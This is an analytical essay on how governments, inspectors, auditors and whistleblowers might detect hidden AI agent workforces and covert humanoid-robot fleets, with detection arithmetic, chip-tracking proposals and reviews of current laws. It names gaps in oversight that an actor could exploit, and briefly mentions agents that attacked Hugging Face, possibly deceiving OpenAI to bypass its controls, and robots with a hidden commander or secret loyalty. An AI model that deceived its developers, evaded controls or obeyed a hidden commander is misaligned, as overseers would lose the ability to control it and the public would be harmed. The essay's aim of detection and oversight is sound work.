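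Rare-earth magnets are the best candidate for tracking. Musk has said that the motors in Optimus's arms need them to work in a small space without overheating, and Fortune cites a 2023 report that put China's share of world production at 92%. China has restricted exports of these magnets since April 2025, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). In October 2026, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) still listed them among the project's unsolved problems. Export licences give Beijing a record of foreign buyers, from which it can learn a good deal about robot production abroad. Foreign governments can learn very little about Chinese production this way, because they have no such record of the magnets that Chinese factories sell to Chinese robot makers, which build almost all the world's humanoids.

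The robots also need space for training. Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000 to 20,000 of them will practise tasks, which would take a lot of floor space. Robots need ongoing repair too, especially while their hands keep breaking. AgiBot told the state-linked Global Times that supply chains and long-term maintenance are entirely separate challenges from building a prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

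The electricity used to charge the robots would do little to reveal them unless they were all in one place. If each robot used 300 watts on average, a million would need 300 megawatts. That is roughly as much as the covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would use, but the robots could draw it in thousands of separate warehouses.

### Kokotajlo's fast scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, thinks robot production could grow much faster than anything in today's industry. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he imagined a company that already has superintelligent AI and a great deal of money. It buys car factories or partners with their owners, then converts the factories to make robots, since cars and robots probably use similar parts and materials. At first it also pays millions of people to work in special economic zones.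 Many have no relevant skills, so the AI watches through their phones and tells them where each part goes.

The robots gradually take over the work and build more factories, machine tools and mining equipment, which produce more robots. Kokotajlo expects controlling the robots to be easy for a superintelligence and thinks physical production is the greater constraint. As an upper limit, he suggests that a fully automated robot economy could double every few weeks, or possibly every few hours, because grass and algae grow that fast. The comparison shows that the laws of physics allow such growth, but it is little evidence of how soon anyone could achieve it with machines that need steel, magnets and working hands.

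Tesla has carried out a small conversion from cars to robots at its factory in Fremont, California. It built its last Model S and Model X cars there in early May 2026, cleared the old line in 46 days, and was reportedly making several hundred robots a week by August. Getting that far took months, as Kokotajlo would predict. But Musk does not expect to reach 20,000 a week until the end of 2027, about 20 months after the last cars, even though Tesla had a working robot design before it began. Lambert describes misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that cannot maintain quality at volume.

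A superintelligence might solve many of those problems faster than Tesla's engineers can. It would have more trouble speeding up the tests, since the surest way to learn whether a robot hand lasts a year is to run it for a year. Growth is much slower in ordinary forecasts than in Kokotajlo's. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts that shipments will grow by nearly 95% a year, passing 510,000 in 2030, and Fortune (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that they could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. Neither forecast assumes superintelligence, so they don't refute his scenario, but they suggest how fast robot numbers might grow without it.

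The scenario also starts very publicly. Grimes's lowest leak rate, without the cap in his formula, gives an average of four leaks a year when a million people are involved. Nobody could hide a special economic zone. An actor following this plan could hope to conceal only the robots' eventual purpose.

### From ten thousand robots to a million

Suppose an actor starts with 10,000 capable robots, loses none, and doubles the number at a constant rate. If d is the doubling time, the number after time t is

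N(t) = 10,000 × 2^(t/d).

Growing from 10,000 robots to a million takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 doublings. If the force doubles every six months, it passes a million after about 3.3 years and reaches 1.28 million after three and a half. Six months is a reasonable doubling time to try because humanoid shipments have been doubling at roughly that rate, though IDC's forecast implies a doubling time of just over a year.

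The figures in the table depend heavily on the doubling time. Half of the million robots are built during the last doubling, and the third column gives the average weekly output in that period. The last column uses a constant detection rate of 0.2 a year.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 1 million | Robots built per week at the end | Chance of detection by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 4.6 months | 167,000 | 7% |
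| 3 months | 1.7 years | 38,000 | 28% |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 19,000 | 49% |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 9,600 | 74% |
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 4,800 | 93% |

Breakdowns slow this growth. If the actor keeps building at the same rate relative to the size of the force but loses robots at a rate of 20% a year, the doubling time rises from six months to seven, and the force takes 3.9 years to reach a million robots.

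Assuming a constant detection rate makes fast building look easier to hide than it would be. By the end, a force that doubled every three weeks would be adding as many robots in under four weeks as factories worldwide installed in all of 2025. Observers would be far more likely to notice that than 4,800 new robots a week. Even the six-month case needs about 19,000 robots a week near the end, almost the full output Tesla hopes to reach on a production line the whole industry is watching.

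Faster growth leaves less time to respond. If watchers find the force when it has 125,000 robots, it is three doublings short of a million. It would reach a million in 18 months if it doubles every six months, or in nine weeks if it doubles every three weeks.

### A secret factory or an openly sold fleet

Someone who builds a secret factory has to hide a large building, its machinery and its deliveries. A man with a drone has filmed the steel frame of Tesla's second Optimus factory going up in Texas, and satellites could photograph the site as easily as they photograph data centres. Converting an existing plant avoids most of the construction, but the plant stops making whatever it made before. When a car goes out of production, its buyers, parts suppliers and assembly workers notice.

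Tesla has not published how many robots it has built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), yet reporters had an approximate weekly figure within about a month. This is weak evidence that a state with guarded plants and frightened workers would be found out. The Soviet Union hid weapons work inside nominally civilian institutes for years, and a government could put a robot production line inside an arms factory, where outsiders already expect secrecy.

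An actor who sells or leases robots openly doesn't need to hide a factory, only who can command the customers' machines. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that a country with enough robots to run its economy also has a military reserve, because new software can turn a warehouse robot into a guard or a soldier in an afternoon. Several armies have already modified commercial four-legged robots from makers such as Unitree, which says it did not authorise this.

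The claim that robots could be repurposed in an afternoon is an exaggeration for now, since Tesla's own robots can't move freely from one factory task to another. RethinkX also accepts that combat would require weapons, tougher machines and secure communications. The weapons would leave their own detectable traces. For labour alone, the robots might need only the software. Even then, a customer who saw them misbehave could lock them in or stop charging them, so a hidden commander would have to act quickly or keep the robots looking normal.

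Evidence that someone secretly commands the robots would be in the software and in the ownership of the companies that control it. An investigator would want to know who can send updates to the robots, whether their owners can refuse them, and whether the AI model inside has a secret loyalty. Leasing makes these questions more pressing, because whoever controlled a platform for managing leased robots might be able to give orders to machines in thousands of buildings. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that companies will set up dedicated platforms of this kind. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. If it can update all of them remotely, so can anyone who takes over the company or steals its passwords.

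Before a shareholder vote on his pay and control, Elon Musk said he was uneasy about building a "robot army" at Tesla without strong influence over the company, according to the investor news service Longport. Shareholders could consider that statement when they voted, but they would have much more trouble finding a hidden account that let one executive override everyone else's instructions to the robots.

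### Would anyone notice the build-up?

A secret robot force is most likely to be noticed when advanced robots are scarce. Suppose governments had agreed to restrict powerful AI chips and capable robots. A covert project that developed a superior AI would still have to turn its designs into machines, probably by building robots to make better robots, and then more chips or drones. If few factories made such machines, each new one would need an explanation, and a large order for actuators or magnets would be suspicious in itself. Governments that had given up their own machines would also have a strong reason to act on what they found.

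That argument doesn't cover a cyberweapon, which needs no factory. It is also weaker under an agreement that restricts AI research but lets the robot industry keep growing, because a covert project could then try to take control of robots that other people had already built, and observers watching for a new factory would miss it.

Current policy is making robots common. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), and the Global Times counts more than 140 Chinese humanoid makers. Foreign analysts can see this build-up, but they would have trouble telling a factory that supplies only theme parks from one that also stocks a government warehouse.

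A hidden force of a given size would be less conspicuous as the industry grew. Ten thousand humanoids would equal about a fifth of the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects makers to ship in 2026, but only 2% of IDC's forecast for 2030. A million would still be very hard to overlook, since they would equal about two years of world output at the 2030 rate. If Tesla's Texas factory reached its long-term target of 10 million robots a year, it could build a million in just over five weeks.

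## International inspection of chips, data centres and factories

A government can learn from satellite images and sales records that its rival has a data centre or a robot factory, but seldom what the rival uses it for. Governments could learn much more by agreeing to inspections of each other's sites. Most already accept inspections of their nuclear material, and that system is a useful starting point for AI.

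### How nuclear inspection works

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear sites. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. It also provides the design of each plant, which inspectors check against the building, looking for features such as a pipe that could carry material away unrecorded. They compare the operator's records with their own measurements. Between visits, cameras watch the material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that the agency aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. For plutonium, it counts 8 kilograms as significant.

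These checks could not find what a state left out of its declaration, as Iraq's hidden nuclear programme showed. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. States that accept it must declare more of their activities, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and admit inspectors to more places, often with 24 hours' notice.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can find microscopic specks of uranium and tell whether it is enriched. In August 2003 inspectors took such samples at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had recently refurbished. The samples contained enriched uranium, and that October Iran admitted testing centrifuges there.

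### What carries over to chips and robots

Declarations, design checks, cameras and seals would all work in a data centre. Counting would work better than it does for uranium, because some uranium always sticks to the inside of a plant's pipes, whereas a chip is either in its rack or not. Few factories make advanced chips, so governments could start a register there, listing each chip's serial number, owner and location. The number of missing chips would be

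chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips scrapped.

If factories had made 2 million chips, and inspectors had found 1.95 million and confirmed that owners had scrapped 30,000, 20,000 would be missing. If those were H100s, they could run 160,000 agents, based on Karnofsky's estimate of the computing each one needs. This calculation is much less reliable for chips sold before the register began, and Epoch AI's database still covers only about half of the world's AI computing.

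Inspectors can't detect secret AI work by wiping surfaces, as they can with uranium enrichment, because a chip leaves no residue that shows what it computed. Enriched uranium in the wrong place is itself evidence, but chips that ran a secret AI workforce yesterday can serve customers today. An inspector who gives 24 hours' notice might therefore find nothing unusual unless the site keeps trustworthy records of past use. Inspectors also can't count AI models as they count uranium, because someone can copy a model and leave the original in place.

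Inspectors at robot factories could count the robots and compare the total with deliveries of motors and magnets, which would make a large undeclared stock hard to build. They could not learn from the count who can command the robots.

### Known sites and unknown ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors must check that an owner's AI models and their outputs were produced as the owner claims, and that the models meet the agreed rules. To detect undeclared activity, they must also establish that the declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centres, and that nobody has enough chips elsewhere to break the rules.

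At a known site, inspectors could account for chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 are unaccounted for. That equals 417 chips running all month, enough to run about 3,300 agents if the chips are H100s. Inspectors would have to decide how many unexplained chip-hours to tolerate, since some chips sit idle or break down in any data centre.

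None of this would reveal an unknown site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspectors leave smaller users alone. That threshold is sensible for rules about developing leading models, but a workforce of several thousand agents could use too few chips to reach it.

### Six layers of verification

The same paper proposes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Each layer, when fully developed, could provide evidence of a violation even if the others failed.

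The first layer of inspection is inside the chip. Security features could make a chip start only with approved software and keep a log of its activity, which inspectors would analyse without seeing the owner's secrets. These logs would give inspectors the most complete view of how a chip is used. But each state would have to trust that the chip's supplier had not built in a weakness, and owners might have to replace older chips.

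In the second layer, devices that both sides have examined would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. The third layer would use sensors such as power meters to estimate a site's total computing. Inspectors would then repeat random samples of the declared work on a small group of computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the declared pieces of work were false, and repeating a false piece always exposed it, 45 samples would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching at least one. Owners could add some versions of these devices to chips they already have.

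The last three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and each country's own intelligence services. These could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues warn that violators could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, including the various ways a country might cheat, but many of the devices have yet to be built or properly tested.

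*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 paper by two MIRI researchers, similarly concludes that most of the methods it examines need years of research. It estimates that one type of secure device for existing chips could be ready in less than two years, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the design of suitable network taps as an open problem. The MIRI researchers point out that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them.

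One of the methods the paper describes as most promising would do little about a hidden AI workforce. It puts chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could not easily train a large model together, but each could still run a model that reads and writes text, which is what most agents need. To control how people use a finished model, the paper suggests security that keeps the model from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre. It says that tracking every running copy would be difficult.

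### Asking the people who work there

An engineer might tell an inspector who ordered a piece of work and why, which can't be learned from a power meter. The MIRI researchers think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues are less sure, saying that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of any accomplices, and interviews depend on how well people lie.

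Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for an AI workforce with few human insiders. For an even chance of a report within a year, each of 50 insiders would need about a 1.4% chance of coming forward, nearly 60 times Grimes's highest leak rate. A good programme might raise the rate by offering money and protection, but nobody has shown that it could do so by that much.

Inspectors choose whom to interview, so they do not have to rely on volunteers. If each of ten employees had an independent 5% chance of giving something away, the inspectors would have about a 40% chance of learning something. The chances would not be independent if all the employees had rehearsed the same story, though inconsistencies can also expose a rehearsed story.

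*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give whistleblowers who report smuggled chips 10% to 30% of any resulting fines. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but it still needed the approval of the House of Representatives. Such a reward may attract an employee of a shipping company in Singapore, but it would probably persuade few people whose own government is running the secret project and can punish their families.

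AI agents might also report violations of international agreements. The MIRI researchers suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to violate such agreements. They think a few years of research could make this feasible for 2024's systems, but it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

### Where the chips are

The MIRI researchers would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. They propose locating each chip once, preferably at the factory, and keeping track of it from then on.

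Several servers around the world could help locate a chip by sending it messages and timing its replies. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key to prove its identity. According to the MIRI paper, protecting this key is the main security problem.

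American politicians have argued about such checks since May 2025, when members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia still called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet such requirements. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

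On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors. Even if each had the computing power of three H100s, together they would make up only about 2% of the AI computing power sold by January 2026. The announcement is some evidence that tracking is possible, but it is not an independent test of whether the software would defeat a determined smuggler.

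Days later, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the chip bill to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The chip bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed it.

Since 19 November 2026, another American rule has required foreign data centres to have a licence to give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing on American chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the peak computing power of about 750 H100s, enough for 6,000 agents on Karnofsky's estimate. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that share work, so splitting a project among linked sites doesn't avoid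 it. American officials also expect exporters to keep records of how these data centres check who owns their customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Together these measures could become part of a chip register, but the United States would run it and it would cover only American chips abroad. It would give the United States little information about chips that China makes for itself, and give China none about data centres in the United States.

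### One hidden site among a thousand

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Imagine 1,000 sites, of which one is hiding a prohibited project. A test catches 90% of hidden projects and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. On average it flags

0.9 hidden sites + 999 × 0.01 innocent sites = 10.89 sites.

Any given flagged site has about an 8% chance (0.9 ÷ 10.89) of being the hidden one. Inspectors can learn almost nothing from the number of flags, because they would expect ten false alarms even if no hidden site existed.

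A thousand is a realistic number for data centres above 10 megawatts. The problem is worse for smaller sites. With one hidden project among 10,000 sites, the same test would wrongly flag about 100 of them, and less than 1% of the flags would be correct.

A government that acted directly on the flags would therefore usually accuse, or sabotage, the wrong site. Follow-up inspections would make the test useful, because inspectors would have to visit only about 11 sites instead of 1,000. A refusal to let them in would also be evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, so that inspectors wouldn't have to prove what was inside.

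A second source of information also helps. The table assumes a second test as accurate as the first.

| When inspectors flag a site | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test is positive | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| Either test is positive | 99% | 20 | 5% |
| Both tests are positive, with independent errors | 81% | 0.1 | 89% |
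| Both tests are positive, but half the innocent sites that fail one fail the other | 81% | 5 | 14% |

Requiring two independent positives makes a flag far more convincing but misses the hidden site more often. The last row shows how much the added confidence depends on independence. A power meter and a heat camera would both react to an aluminium smelter, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Power records and an employee's report would be a better pair. If inspectors can visit every flagged site, they should investigate when either source is positive, because this would take only about 21 visits and nearly always include the hidden site. If the next step is an accusation or an attack, independent sources should agree first.

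### Whether AI helps the concealer or the detector

AI can replace some of the specialists a secret project would otherwise need, but it can also help analysts search satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog modelled these opposing effects mathematically for nuclear weapons. In their model, concealment has a score P, which starts at 20, and detection has a score D, which starts at 50. The higher P − D is, the more likely a secret programme is to escape notice.

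They expect P to rise smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. They expect D to rise in steps, because governments have tended to adopt better detection methods only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. At the usual pace, D gains 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. In a "moonshot" programme of early investment, it gains 12 points in the first year, 10 in the third and 10 in the sixth.

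The table gives the model's expected number of secret weapons programmes that go undetected in ten years. In the last two columns, states make more attempts when concealment is far ahead.

| Initial doubling time of P | Usual detection | Early investment | Usual detection, more attempts | Early investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | about 0 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
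| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Early investment works very well if concealment improves slowly. It hardly helps if concealment improves very fast, unless it also discourages attempts. In the fastest case, P overtakes D after about 13 months at the usual pace of detection, and early investment delays that by only about four months.

The paper presents its model as a heuristic, and much of the result follows from its assumptions. Concealment can reach 120 points, but detection never gets above 82 even with early investment, so sufficiently fast progress must favour the concealer. The paper also says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. But under its own formula, the chance of escaping detection would fall from 90% to 85% at most, which would reduce the risk by about 6%.

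Some scholars doubt that AI will make concealment that much easier. Allison and Herzog discuss Montgomery's argument that states struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as they have with complicated hardware. They reply that general-purpose AI is already widespread, so states probably have people who can use it. Their reply is convincing for design work, but less so for the factories and materials that a bomb still requires.

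Better AI makes an AI workforce easier to conceal if it reduces the number of chips each agent needs. It also helps detectors, most of all where they already have records to search. An AI system could read every log at a declared data centre or compare millions of customs forms with a chip register. It can't read logs that a government refuses to hand over, so detectors would benefit much less without an agreement that gives them access.

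### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share.

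In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains some of what the planned channel still lacks. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. The channel would probably also need technical staff.

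A state would not announce a secret project through this channel, but the channel could still reduce the damage from false alarms. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could reassure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Inspectors with access to the agents' logs could help establish whether anyone had ordered the attack.

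Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither of the AI announcements that followed from the meeting provides for inspections. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

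### The case against verified agreements, and the replies

Many critics think political disagreement will block inspections, whether or not the technology works. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, says Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The Americans have been reluctant too. In May 2026 the policy researcher Aalok Mehta saw almost no support among them for formal talks with China on governing AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in November that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

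Supporters reply that a crisis can change this quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union found ways to cooperate. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, and two months later he announced some. This is a good reason to develop inspection methods now, since several need years of work. An agreement made in a hurry would have to rely on visits, cameras and interviews instead.

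Another objection is that inspectors would learn secrets. A company's models and code are valuable, and a government would worry about admitting foreigners to a site also used for military work. Equipment that checks a claim without revealing the data behind it could address this, but it isn't ready. The MIRI researchers' alternative of giving inspectors more access would work sooner, but governments would have to accept the exposure they are worried about.

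Baker and colleagues suggest that countries might be more willing to admit inspectors if they could buy more chips in return. The United States restricts chip sales to whole countries partly because it can't see how buyers use the chips. If it could verify their use, it could sell more of them to China. The offer may be becoming less attractive to China, however. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are already allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own supply.

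States could also comply fully with an agreement that doesn't reduce the risk. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a state obeys a technical rule is a separate problem from choosing a rule that reduces the risk. Inspectors might correctly report that nobody had trained a forbidden model while a government ran millions of agents on a permitted one. An agreement meant to prevent hidden AI workforces would need to limit how many agents each side may run and what they may do. To check those limits, inspectors would need records of everyday use, which are more sensitive than a count of chips.

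## Domestic oversight of companies, governments and labour markets

A government can examine a company on its own territory without a treaty. It can pass a law requiring the company to hand over its records, and it already collects information about people's wages, taxes and payments. It could use these powers to find a hidden workforce long before foreign inspectors did, unless it was running the workforce itself.

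### What AI companies have to disclose

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law came into force in January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish a safety plan and start having it audited, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

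None of these laws appears to require a company to disclose how many agents it runs internally or what they are for. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* come closest. They require large developers to send state officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the same requirement from New York's law. A catastrophe means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. An executive with 80,000 agents doing secret research might honestly conclude that they posed no such risk. California and Illinois also exempt the summaries from public records laws, so the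 public would not see them.

The definitions leave other gaps. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts in 2025 and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. California and Illinois have since defined it as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish a transparency report on it. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the summaries, so a company that lived on investors' money and sold nothing would be exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not apply at all to companies that only use or host other developers' models. Someone could therefore run an enormous AI workforce on a freely available model without having to report it there.

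Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The agents' attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to bypass its controls and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from a model's provider, test the model directly or through independent experts, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission could ask about a provider's internal agents if it needed the answer to judge whether the provider was complying with the EU's AI Act. But the documents providers must routinely prepare don't include a count of agents.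 The act mainly covers models on the European market, so a company that never released its best model there could argue that the act didn't apply to that model.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. No court can enforce it, and its reported terms do not include disclosing the number or purpose of internal agents.

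Stix and colleagues propose that companies describe a new model's abilities and safeguards to selected government agencies before using it internally. A board at each company would approve internal uses, and a team would monitor them. Companies might accept this in return for government help with energy and security. A simpler option would be a short form stating how much computing internal agents used each month, how many ran, what they worked on and who authorised them. According to IRMI, the New York office that will oversee the law sits in the state's Department of Financial Services and may make rules to implement it. Nobody has tested whether the office could require such a form.

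### Auditors and embedded evaluators

A company hiding a workforce could lie on the form. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety plans. An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not require audits, and legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Based on the figures OpenAI has given for its heaviest users, $1 million would pay for about three days of computing for 50 researchers.

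Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Each audited company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which might reveal that one executive can start thousands of agents without anyone else's approval. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and a safety plan it wrote itself. An annual visit could also come too late. A four-month project that began at a random time would have only a one-in-three chance of being under way on the day of the visit, so the auditor would have to examine logs from the whole year.

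Evaluators who worked inside the company could watch continuously. In September 2026, Anthropic committed itself to admitting outside evaluators on this basis, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Suppose 300 of a company's 30,000 agents belong to a secret project, and an evaluator reads n agent sessions chosen at random. The chance of reading at least one from the project is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ.

A small team could read 299 randomly chosen sessions in a week or two, which would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one session of secret work. If the work looked so ordinary that a reader recognised it only one time in ten, the team would need to read about 3,000 sessions for the same chance. Random sampling is a much more promising way to find quiet agents than reading only the transcripts that automated monitors flag.

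The calculation assumes that the evaluator has a complete list of sessions. A company's leaders could leave secret sessions off the list, so the evaluator would also need to account for the site's chip-hours, using meters the leaders couldn't alter. The evaluator would need the right to report to someone outside the company. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can end the evaluator's access when it becomes inconvenient.

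### Computing records and agent identifiers

Computing records show which teams used the chips and for how long. If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider has a separate record, though it may not know what the work was for. If the company owns its data centres, there is no such outside record. Forethought recommends that AI developers log internal use and share who is using AI, for what purpose and with how much computing. It also points out that courts can demand logs as evidence, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer keeping fewer.

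An agent identifier would work rather like a car's number plate. A trusted body would issue each agent with a digital credential linked to a responsible person or company. A bank or website could check the credential before dealing with the agent, and a court could order the issuer to name the person behind it. Inside a company, security staff could look for agents running without a valid identifier.

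Identifiers would help most with agents that hire people, rent servers or move money. Agents that stayed inside one data centre might never deal with anyone who checked, and an agent using a borrowed human account could pass as a person. An identifier shows who started an agent, but not what it is doing, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face could all have carried valid ones. Neither the California nor the Illinois law requires identifiers.

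### Protecting people who speak up

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done in response. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except for those that accuse them personally. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

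These protections cover employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who allocates chips or an accountant who pays the electricity bill is more likely to notice a hidden AI workforce, but usually wouldn't be covered. California's legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Ordinary whistleblower laws still protect other employees who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but running a secret AI workforce may not break any law. A duty to disclose internal agents would help too, because concealing them would then be an offence that any employee could report.

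Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert independent people when a user asks for help with a coup. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that developers would have to train this behaviour deliberately and test it often.

### Wages, identities and payments

Governments have far more experience of finding hidden human workers. In most countries, labour inspectors may enter a workplace without warning and question the people there. They can notice locked doors, confiscated passports and workers who aren't on the payroll. But there are few inspectors. The International Labour Organization's benchmark for rich countries is one for every 10,000 workers. At that ratio, an inspector who visited 400 workplaces a year, each with 20 workers, would need 15 months to see them all once. Inspectors also wouldn't have a private house full of laptops on their list of workplaces to visit.

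Payroll and tax records cover many more people. A tax office can search them for one person who seems to hold five full-time jobs, or for wages paid to someone who isn't in the national register. It has more trouble detecting that one group controls many real people in real jobs. In the 2010s, a Polish gang put as many as 400 people to work on British farms and in factories and recycling plants, and took most of their wages through bank accounts it controlled. Each worker's payslip could have looked normal. Police began their main investigation after victims spoke to a charity.

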